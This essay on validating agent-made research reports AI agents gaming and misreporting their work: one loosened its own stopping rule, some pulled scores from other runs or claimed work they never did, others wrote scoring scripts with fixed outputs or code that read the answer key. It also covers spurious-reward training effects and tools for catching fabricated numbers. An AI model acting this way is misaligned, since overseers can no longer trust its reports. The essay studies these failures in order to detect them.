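In an essay on seven popular reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu describe a similar problem. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than its official or standardized results. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than a properly measured starting model. One of the seven papers contains the best-known example of a result that depends on the model family.

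### Training with random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with other rules for giving rewards, including a coin toss, and tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

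| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On a Qwen model, rewards assigned by coin toss gave almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but on Llama and OLMo models, random rewards helped little or made results worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. An agent that tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

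Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while it reasons, although nothing runs the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with such code and 28.0% without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute this increase to clipping, a limit that GRPO places on each update, which can strengthen behavior the model already shows.

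Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirms that random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not a Llama model. It also finds that part of the gain may come from a prompt format that makes the untrained Qwen model look worse than it is.

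Neither explanation covers all the later results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got gains from random rewards with clipping switched off. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's outputs also improved with random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, although training without clipping later became unstable. A smaller Qwen-Math model gained much less. They conclude that the model's strength on the task matters more than its family.

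In the cleanest comparison, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from just after the start of the next stage. The later version had seen only 5 billion more tokens, after 3.9 trillion, but those tokens came from a more selective mixture of data. The researchers then trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

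The two versions have the same design and size, so neither design nor size can explain the difference. The problems were newly generated, so leaked test answers are unlikely to explain all of it. *Checking the Checkers* still calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Whatever the cause, an agent that reports that a new reward improves a model should also train that model with random rewards, as a placebo, and count only the improvement beyond what the random rewards produce.

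### Choosing the families and reporting the results

The agent should choose the model families before it sees any results, because otherwise it may leave out one where the method did poorly. The families should differ in whatever the method depends on. This includes the design of the layers and the magnitude of their inputs for a quantization method, and is mostly the data the model has already been trained on for a training method.

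Closely related models count as one family, because Shao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually responded alike, probably because they were trained on similar data. A newer generation of the same family may not be an independent test either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorized test problems in Qwen3-8B as in the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and none in Llama or OLMo.

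Models with different family names can also share training. The Llama model that improved when trained with random rewards has Llama's design, but it learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another company's model. A Qwen model trained on the same outputs would share an important part of its training with this Llama model. It is therefore worth checking where each model's training data came from before counting it as a separate family.

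If the agent tunes a method on Llama and reuses the settings on Gemma, a poor result may be due to the method or only to the settings. The agent can instead fix all settings in advance, which shows how the method performs without adjustment. Or it can tune the method separately for each family, using the same number of attempts and data that it doesn't use for the final score. In either case, it should treat the baseline the same way.

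The report should then give the result for every model, including failures, and the range. "Between 0.1% and 74% on three models" is more useful than "31% on average", because readers can see from it that they should test their own model first.

The next step is to look for a property of the models that explains why the gain varies, but with so few models it is easy to find one by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so an irrelevant property has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking them exactly by the size of the gain, in either ascending or descending order. An agent that tries 40 unrelated properties has about an even chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

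A suspected property therefore needs its own test. The agent can measure the property on a new family and write down the expected gain before running the method. Better still, it can change the property within one model. To test whether uneven inputs explain the effect of column order, it could multiply a few of a layer's inputs by ten and divide their weights by ten. The original model's outputs would stay the same, but the layer's inputs would be more uneven, so a better order should help more. Shao and colleagues similarly prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason in code. Its accuracy rose without any training, which supports their view that code reasoning is part of the explanation.

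### How much a handful of families can show

Suppose a method fails on a share p of all model families. If the agent draws k families independently and at random, the chance that the method works on all of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with k successes at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The last column of the table shows how likely the agent is to see at least one failure if the method fails on a fifth of all model families.

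| Families tested, all successful | Share on which the method could still fail | Chance of catching a 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 29 | 10% | more than 99% |

Three or five successes are therefore weak evidence that a method works in general. But testing a few families is a good way to catch a method that often fails. If a method fails on half of all families, a test on three chosen at random will find at least one failure 88% of the time. One clear failure is also enough to refute the claim that a method always works.

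Real tests are weaker than the table suggests because researchers don't choose model families at random. They pick models with freely available weights that fit on their hardware and that other papers use. Developers also copy one another's designs, train on much of the same web text and use the outputs of the same strong models. Yi, for example, largely follows Llama's design, so the five families in the Berlin project may provide fewer than five independent tests of a method that depends on design.

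The experiments with deliberately wrong rewards show how much it matters whether related models are counted separately. These rewards improved all four of the Qwen models that Shao and colleagues tested. Counting those models as four independent families would imply that such rewards fail on at most 53% of families. Counting them as one family raises the limit to 95%, so the failures on Llama and OLMo are not surprising.

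Correlation between families also makes their average result less precise. If the results of any two families have a correlation of ρ, then k families estimate the average only as precisely as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With ρ = 0.5, ten families are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. Adding one very different family is then better than adding several similar ones.

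### Methods found by agents on new models and data

An agent that searches for a high score may find a method that works only on the model and data used to measure that score. Held-out tests, which use data the agent never sees during the search, can reveal this. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the largest set of such tests for agent-made training methods. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters from five families. For each kind, the agents could try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while another stayed hidden from them.

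The top method for every problem beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then applied one leading method per problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and all ten gains carried over. Six of the larger models came from the same family as the original and four from another. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of 26%, and the four successes across families are compatible with a rate of 53%. Each method was tested on only one larger model, so the study gives better evidence about the agents' methods as a group than about any one of them.

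The researchers used scores on the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test on larger models, so those scores slightly overstate how well the methods work. But they also ran an automated audit, which they didn't use to choose methods, in which an AI model tries to provoke misbehavior over several turns of conversation. The new methods did better in the audit than the untrained models on almost every problem, at both model sizes. When the agents could optimize only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalize, so varied tests are useful during the search as well as afterwards.

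Anthropic's earlier project, in which agents trained a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, had more mixed results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. It failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

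The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used a different method, which had recovered 78% of the performance gap on the small models but added only 0.5 points on the production model. This method also depended on the model's untrained preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct the labels. The researchers tried only a forced choice between A and B, and they suspect that a better way of asking the model might have helped. Both failures therefore suggest that these methods work only if the strong model already makes fairly good guesses, which someone could check in minutes before starting a large training run.

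The same approach works outside machine learning, where different kinds of problems take the place of model families. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (Woo, 2026) describes agents that rewrote programs for finding stable arrangements of atoms and the paths of chemical reactions. The agents tried to reduce the number of force evaluations, the calculations that take up most of the computing time in accurate simulations. On molecules, materials and reactions the agents had never seen, programs by Claude Opus 5 needed 1.81 times fewer force evaluations on average than the standard methods. Reporting only the best run for each task would have raised this figure to 2.46.

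Woo also had to remove five of the 24 reactions intended for the final test because they were already in the agents' development set under other names. The remaining 19 still exposed problems in five programs that had passed every check during the search. One of these programs appeared to need only 438 force evaluations per reaction, but it had loosened its own stopping rule. With the penalty for its rejected results included, the figure was 1,109.

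Even this test covered a limited range, because in every problem where atoms settle into a stable arrangement, they started close to one. On drug-like molecules that started far from a stable arrangement, the best new programs needed more force evaluations than the existing program Sella and failed more often. A held-out set shows that a method works on new problems of a similar kind, so the report should describe what kind of problems the set contains.

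*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent better methods for 140 machine-learning tasks. It tests each method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Existing methods must first reproduce their published results in the same code, which guards against broken baselines. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in each setting, so a weak result in one setting lowers it more than an ordinary average would. For example, a method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.57, and a zero in any setting makes the task score zero.

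In one experiment, two automated search methods got feedback from only two of the three settings. Their scores on those two held steady or rose, while their scores on the third fell. The models in these experiments are no longer the best available, but better optimizers could have the same problem if their feedback comes from too few settings.

### When one family is enough

Testing five families takes five times as much compute as testing one, so it helps to spend the runs well. Suppose the true gain varies between families with a standard deviation τ, and a single measurement has noise σ. With k independently chosen families and n seeds for each, the standard error of the average gain is

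√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

Suppose the standard deviation between model families (τ) is 10 percentage points and the standard deviation between seeds (σ) is 1. Twelve measurements then give a standard error of 7.1 points with two families and six seeds each, but 2.9 points with twelve families and one seed each. When families differ far more than seeds do, adding families reduces the standard error more than adding seeds. A few repeated runs on one or two families are still necessary to estimate σ.

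The agent can also test one family at a time, starting with the one where the method is most likely to fail. If the method fails there even after fair tuning, the agent can't make a general claim and may not need the other runs.

One model family is enough if the claim concerns only that family. A company that uses only Llama-3.1-8B has little reason to care how column order affects Gemma. One model can also refute a general claim, and it is enough for finding bugs or deciding whether an idea deserves a wider test. If someone has proved a formula for all matrices, only its usefulness needs testing on several families.

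The wording should then match the evidence:

| What the agent tested | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| One model | "Lowers perplexity by 20% on Qwen-1.5B at 4 bits; not tested on other models" |
| Four models from one family | "Helps on all four Qwen models tested" |
| Several families, similar gains | "Helps on all five families tested, by 4% to 7%" |
| Several families, very different gains | "Lowers perplexity by between 0.1% and 74%, depending on the model" |

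The model's name belongs in the same sentence as the number, because readers often quote a headline result without its limitations. The 5% gain on Muon, for example, should be reported as a result for one model design and one dataset. The pruning results support a broader statement because they come from three model families.

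## Having someone else recompute the reported numbers

The claim "Lowers perplexity by 20% on Qwen-1.5B" is carefully worded, but a reader still has to trust the agent for the 20%. Independent recomputation means computing a reported number again with an evaluator the agent does not control. In the GPTQ project, another person would take the submitted program, quantize the model again and measure perplexity with their own copy of the scoring script.

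Four conditions make such a recomputation independent:

- *A clean environment.* The person starts with an empty folder and copies in only what the agent submitted. Otherwise the program may depend on a leftover file or setting that nobody else has.
- *The original evaluator.* The scoring program comes from whoever set the benchmark, because the agent may have changed the copy in its own folder.
- *The submitted code.* The person runs the version that the report describes, without repairing or improving it.
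- *No access for the agent.* The agent can't edit the evaluator, choose which run counts or adjust its program after seeing the new score.

A check that an agent writes for its own work can repeat the agent's mistakes. In a run from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two sizes, but the program that launched the experiments listed the functions at only one size. The agent built its completeness check from the same list, so the check counted 41 of 41 runs as complete even though the agent had never started four of the planned experiments. Anyone who compared the results with the original plan would have noticed the missing experiments.

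Scoring the agent's saved predictions again would catch a copying error or a mistake in the scoring formula. Checking that the submitted program produced those predictions requires running the program again.

### Three questions about one number

Suppose a report gives a perplexity of 9.22 for group quantization on a Llama model. There are three different things to check:

- Does 9.22 appear anywhere in the agent's files?
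- Does it come from the run that the report describes, with that model, that method and the full test text?
- Does that run give 9.22 again?

A reported number can pass one check and fail another. A reported 9.22, for example, might appear in the files only as the duration of a training step in seconds. Or it might come from the right run, but nobody can repeat that run because a file is missing. The program might also give 9.22 again even though the agent never saved the original result, in which case the number is right and only the record is incomplete.

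A text search takes a second. To find out where a reported number came from, a checker follows its provenance, the recorded path back to the run that produced it. Of these checks, only repeating the run needs much compute.

### The ScientistOne audit

Researchers at Google repeated the runs behind dozens of agent-written papers for the audit in *ScientistOne*. Five research systems, all using the same language model, each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, or 75 papers in total. The score check works like this:

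1. Software puts each paper, its program and its bibliography into a standard format.
2. A language model finds the headline score in the paper.
3. The benchmark's own evaluator runs the submitted program five times.
4. Software compares the reported score with the mean of those five runs. The two agree if they differ by at most 1% of the mean or three standard deviations, whichever is larger.
5. People review every mismatch and remove any that the audit itself caused, for example by extracting the wrong score.

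If r is the reported score, s̄ the mean of the five runs and σ their standard deviation, the paper passes when

|r − s̄| / |s̄| ≤ max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|)

The researchers left one of the five problems out of this check because its score depends partly on machine speed. That left 12 papers per system.

One problem is to distribute several language models across a set of GPUs, where a higher score is better. A paper by Sakana's AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, but its program scored 22.79. A tolerance of 1% allows scores from 22.56 to 23.02, and 25.39 is 11.4% above 22.79. Noise could account for a gap that large only if the standard deviation were at least 3.8% of the mean.

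The auditors found 25.39 in a file of ablation results. An ablation removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Sakana's system had chosen its final program from the early stages of its search, but the language model that wrote the paper received results from every stage and picked a better score from a later one. So 25.39 was a real result, but from a different program. A human expert's solution scores 21.89, so the error turned a 4% lead over the expert into a 16% lead.

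The table also shows how often the method described in the paper matched the code, according to a majority vote of AI judges.

| System | Reported score confirmed | Description matches code |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

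The four baseline systems passed 30 of 48 score checks. ScientistOne passed all 12, but its true failure rate could still be 22%, even if we treat the papers as independent. The ranking of the systems is also less reliable than the individual errors found, because the Google researchers had to adapt the other systems to these problems. They rewrote instructions in 14 places before Sakana's system produced valid solutions.

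### Why a score fails to match

The failed checks had very different causes, and some of them don't show that the agent's number was wrong:

| Cause | Example from the audit | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Score taken from another run | 25.39 from an ablation; the submitted program scores 22.79 | Report the submitted program's own score |
| Missing files | 5 of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were absent | Get the files and run the program again |
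| Different evaluator | The agent's copy contained a patch that the official version lacks | Use the official score and explain the difference |
| Settings lost on rerun | 26.26 with tuned settings, 22.34 with the defaults | Write the final settings into the program |
| Unseeded noise | Scores for a scheduling problem varied by 2–3% | Fix the seeds or average more runs |

The lost settings show how the audit's own environment can change a result. The program tuned itself only if a certain system variable was absent. The official test defined that variable, so the program skipped the tuning and used its defaults. In such a case, the right verdict is "not reproduced" until someone finds the cause.

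Other errors were visible without running anything. One paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the agent had substituted its own measure. Another treated a cost as if higher were better, so the worst result looked like the best. It takes seconds to check that every score is within the possible range and that the report is right about whether higher or lower is better.

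### How close is close enough

An auditor should record the direction of every gap between the reported and recomputed numbers, including gaps within the tolerance. In 13 of the 22 errors that the auditors confirmed, the paper and the program gave different values for the same measure. Nine of these gaps were below 5%, and the reported score was the better one in all nine. If the gaps were noise, equally likely to go either way, that would happen once in 512 cases. The agents may well have reported their best runs.

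The limit of three standard deviations is stricter than it sounds, because with five new runs and normally distributed noise it would reject about 5% of honestly reported single-run scores. If σ is the standard deviation of single-run scores, the difference between one such score and the mean of five new runs has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/5), or about 1.1σ. The auditor also has to estimate σ from only five runs. With twenty runs, the limit would reject fewer than 1% of honest scores. A score just outside the limit is therefore a reason to run the evaluator more times before accusing anyone of an error.

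The 1% minimum tolerance can be too generous. If ordinary GPTQ has a perplexity of 6.50 and the agent reports 6.44 for a new column order, the claimed gain is 0.9%. A rerun that gives 6.50 shows no gain, yet it passes because it is within 1% of the reported score. The tolerance should be much smaller than the claimed improvement. The baseline should also be recomputed in the same environment as the new method, and the resulting gain compared with the reported one, since a change of machine or software may shift both scores together.

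### 135 papers on open problems

Many research questions have no official evaluator. *Into the Unknown*, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 15 such questions, most of them from scientists who have worked at US national laboratories. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every question. An AI judge then compared the 135 papers with the agents' code and logs.

It found integrity defects in 114 of them. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. Many papers had several of these defects. A single failed criterion was enough to fail a paper, but 104 would still have failed with a pass mark of 90%. All 21 papers that passed came from three agents: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5.

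In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the judge's verdicts on the same 135 papers to study where unsupported numbers come from. These verdicts depend to some extent on the choice of judge. Typical defects were small misstatements of what the agent had done, such as a claim of 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

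The researchers also traced 211 reported results from 18 papers by hand. They found the right source for 158 and no proper support for 53. For 47 of those 53, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they put this share at 81%. In one case an agent had reported a standard deviation as an average error, and in another it had presented the result of one seed as the mean of three.

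Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment and seldom invent them, but their data leave room for doubt. When they searched the files for values constructed to be wrong, they found 88% of them. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 46 would therefore have appeared in the files by chance, which is close to the number the researchers found. Some individual cases are convincing, but the 81% match rate can't be used to estimate how many numbers the agents made up.

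### Why finding a number in the files proves little

Chance matches are common because agents save so many numbers. Only about 1,000 three-decimal values lie between 0 and 1. If an agent's files contain 2,000 results spread evenly over that range, a made-up value has an 86% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of matching at least one of them. In the study of the 18 papers, a simple search accepted 87–95% of the numbers that had no proper support.

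Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number. It works without a language model:

1. It extracts each number from the paper with the surrounding text or, in a table, with the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to that number. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number typed there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
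3. It measures how many words the claim and the entry share.
4. It repeats the comparison with ten nearby values as decoys, and certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all ten.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

If the claim contains the words "perplexity, Llama, group, quantization" and the entry contains "perplexity, Llama, group, seed", they share three of five distinct words, and the score is 3/(√5 · √4) = 0.67. The checker requires a score of only 0.12 because real sentences contain many irrelevant words.

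One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the name half_chain_entropy_bits, which scored 0.38, and none of the decoys from 0.8739 to 0.8759 scored as high. The checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

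Human labels confirmed 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. The checker certified only 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, but would have certified 18.9% without the decoys. The decoys protect mainly against invented numbers, while most of the protection against misattributed numbers comes from the word score.

The drawback is that the check finds only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source. In the final test, people could trace more than half of the numbers it left uncertified. It often misses numbers in sentences that report several results, because the extra words lower the score. Someone therefore has to look at the uncertified numbers, and it would be unfair to count them as errors.

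A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. In the final comparison, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. It makes sense to accept numbers that pass both and have people check the rest.

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for the other seven agents. These rates don't directly measure honesty, because the checker must find some agents' results much more easily than others'. If it found only a third of the traceable numbers for every agent, it could not have certified 76% for any of them. Clear names in the result files probably explain part of the gap.

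### Recording the source while writing

Reported numbers are easier to trace if the agent records the source of each one as it writes. ScientistOne's writing program tags every numerical claim with a line number from the experiment log, and a verifier compares the claimed value with the logged one. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched (98.1%). Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and the researchers found at most four real mismatches.

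The verifier behind that rate accepted differences of up to 5%, which is larger than many claimed improvements. For example, a reported perplexity of 9.6 would match a logged 9.22. The system had also used the verifier to correct its drafts before release. The rate shows that the finished papers agree closely with the logs, but not that the logged experiments were sound.

*PAPERANCHOR* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) has the agent supply a few lines of code for every number it adds or changes while writing, to calculate the unrounded value from raw data. For a perplexity, the code would read the saved token probabilities and apply the formula. The code may not contain the printed number, and it may only read files that existed before the writing session and haven't changed since. If the agent types 84.8 and the calculation gives 81.8421, the agent gets a message with the correct value.

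From a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added to papers, people recomputed 122 by hand, including all the suspicious ones, and found 16 errors. PaperAnchor caught 14 of them, while a search for stored values caught 3. PaperAnchor also raised 27 false alarms, compared with 8 for the search. PaperAnchor missed the other two errors because the agent's code calculated a slightly different quantity from the one described in the sentence. In one case, the code counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the correct number was 12.

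The timing of the check mattered as much as the check itself. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them:

| How the check ran | Planted errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| Available, if the agent chose to use it | 2.96 |
| Automatically after each edit | 0 |

The automatic check also removed every error when the instructions told the agent not to weaken the paper's main results. Claude Opus 5.5 left no errors even when the check was optional, so a stronger agent may need less enforcement. All the planted errors were in numbers that already had correct code, which is the easiest case for this method. Because the agent writes the calculation itself, PaperAnchor is a good safeguard against slips but does not replace an independent recomputation.

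### Reading the code before running it

Reported numbers can sometimes be checked without a full rerun. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system that gives a coding agent a finished paper and its code. The agent lists the numerical results and figures, then looks for contradictions in the code and logs. It runs experiments only for claims it can't settle this way, and classifies each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated.

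The system checked 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. It verified 50.0% and classified 21.2% as "fabricated", which covers any mismatch between the paper and its data, procedure or results, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It could not settle the other 28.8%, usually because the code was missing or insufficient.

Most of the mismatches were in the procedure, for example when a program used fixed or simulated values in place of part of an experiment. Wrongly reported results were much rarer, at 3.0% of all claims, and 86% of those contradicted logs that the agents had saved. One paper gave an improvement of about 10 percentage points where the result file had 2.2. Nobody needs a GPU to find such an error. (The system reads the logs first, so it had fewer chances to discover a mismatch by running code.)

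Human experts confirmed 142 of 144 detected fabrications in a sample of 30 papers. They didn't search those papers for fabrications that the detection system had missed, so the true share of fabricated claims could be higher than 21.2%. The share also ranges from 0.4% for the newest system, released in 2026, to 53.6% for one from 2025, so the average is a poor estimate for current agents.

Chen and colleagues also examined AI reviews of papers submitted to a 2025 conference for AI authors. The reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims that the system found in those papers. They relied mainly on contradictions within the text, but a paper's text can be consistent even when its code does something different.

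### What a matching number does not show

An independent person can confirm a reported number even when the method behind it is wrong. For example, a GPTQ program whose adjustments are half the right size will give the same disappointing perplexity on every machine, so someone rerunning it can match the number to the last digit without learning that the formula is wrong.

Several papers in the ScientistOne audit have this kind of mismatch between score and method. DeepScientist's scores passed 11 of 12 checks, but only 5 of its 15 papers described what the code did. ScientistOne itself wrote a paper that described its solver as using "LLM-guided evolutionary search". The reported score was correct, but the solver was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the rerun, but its code contained none of the three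 techniques the paper credited for its success.

A rerun can reproduce an invented result if the auditor uses the agent's own scoring code. One conference paper examined by Chen and colleagues reported a success rate of 85.5%, with an uncertainty of 4.5 points. Its evaluation script started from a fixed value of 0.85 and added random noise, so it would return roughly the same rate every time. Some code also games a genuine evaluator, and a rerun will reproduce that score too.

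To test the method as well as the number, someone has to write a new program from the report's description, without looking at the original code. If the new program gets a similar score, the described method probably works. If it doesn't, the description may be incomplete, or the original score may have come from something the report doesn't mention. This takes far more work than a rerun, though a second agent can do much of it, so it is worth doing mainly for the few claims that a large training run or a published conclusion depends on.

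## How far the checkers can be trusted

A second agent can rerun a program or rewrite it from a description, but it can make mistakes, and so can a human expert. The table compares the possible checkers.

| Checker | Usually finds | Often misses | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Problems visible in its own logs | Its own misunderstandings; it may also ignore what it finds | Almost nothing |
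| A fresh copy of the same model | Much the same errors | Mistakes typical of that model | Cents to read a paper, up to an hour or so to rerun the code |
| A different model | Some errors the first model overlooks | Errors that both models make | About the same |
| A program without a language model | Wrong numbers, missing runs, broken formulas | Anything nobody wrote a test for | Work to write, usually little to run |
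| A human expert | Wrong interpretations, claims that go too far | Faults in code and data | Two hours or more per project |

### The same model or a different one

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the first three checkers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Opus reviewed this work either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new one. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed it.

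Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall R (the share of real errors that the checker reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Opus scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both scores look low partly because any real flaw that Song hadn't planted counted as a false alarm. The smallest Gemini model did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Repeating the review may even do harm, since a second round in an earlier experiment by Song produced 62% more false alarms and found no more of the real errors.

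A second review was more useful when it came from a different model than when it came from a fresh copy of the same one. Two reviews by fresh copies of Opus found about 64 of 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one review by a fresh copy of Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found about 85 (56.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was good at reviewing rather than because it differed from Opus. These models are now out of date, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages.

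### Reading a paper and running its code

The experiment with 936 agents, *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), provides much more evidence about agents as reviewers. It began with one laboratory and expanded to five and then 35. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

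The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. Its referees read only the text. According to Maier, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts are broken, an objection therefore raises the probability that a draft is broken from 50% to only 52% (11/21).

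A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited:

| Referee's rating | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Running code can show whether a flaw is serious because the result depends on the data, not on how the agent describes the flaw. Suppose a report on a new column order for GPTQ admits that some of the sample text also appears in the test set. A referee who reads only the report can't tell how much the overlap matters, but a script can remove the overlapping text and measure perplexity again. If the gain shrinks from 5% to 4.8%, the overlap was harmless, but if the gain disappears, the headline result is wrong even though the agent disclosed the problem.

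The referees' ratings were somewhat informative, since major criticisms overturned the result more than twice as often as minor ones. But an editor who tested only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that changed the conclusion. These are counts of criticisms, and several may concern the same paper. A script can also test the wrong thing, so someone should read it before accepting that it has overturned a result.

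Reading the code helps, even if no one runs it. When the referees ran out of credit, the journal's editor read the code instead. In 15 minutes it found three gaps between code and claims, and it warned about them. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The weakness of text-only review affects one of the study's own results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but in need of human guidance. In a blinded comparison with human preprints, two Gemini models that read only the text scored 202 agent papers about two points higher for rigor on a ten-point scale. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory. Ahmad and colleagues also tried 21 text-only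 judge configurations on text with the words scrambled, and all 21 failed this basic test.

### An agent that repeats the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a checker that uses Claude Code. It reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code to repeat the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold on new models or data. They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Agents had carried out 20 of the projects, and people had carried out the other ten. A human expert also checked each project with the same pass-or-fail checklist.

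The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 more that the experts had missed. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original program had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention and the human expert hadn't noticed.

The comparison somewhat favors MechEvalAgent. It checked every project three times, and a failure in any one run counted, while each expert checked a project once. Some of the 51 extra failures reflect different readings of the checklist, for example about whether repeated code counts as redundant. The experts still rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they co-wrote the paper, and outside experts might have been stricter.

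The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures the agent and the experts both missed. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the failures that the experts found (67 of 87). It found 118 failures in total, so if it found the same share of all failures, there were about 153. The agent and the experts together found 138, so both missed about 15. The true number missed is lower if some of the 118 were false alarms, and higher if people and agents tend to overlook the same things.

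Running the code greatly improved agreement with the experts. MechEvalAgent, which could run it, agreed with them on more than 80% of the checklist items. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45% on average. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing because they marked too many items as failed.

MechEvalAgent was also faster than the experts, who needed 2.2 hours per project on average. It usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

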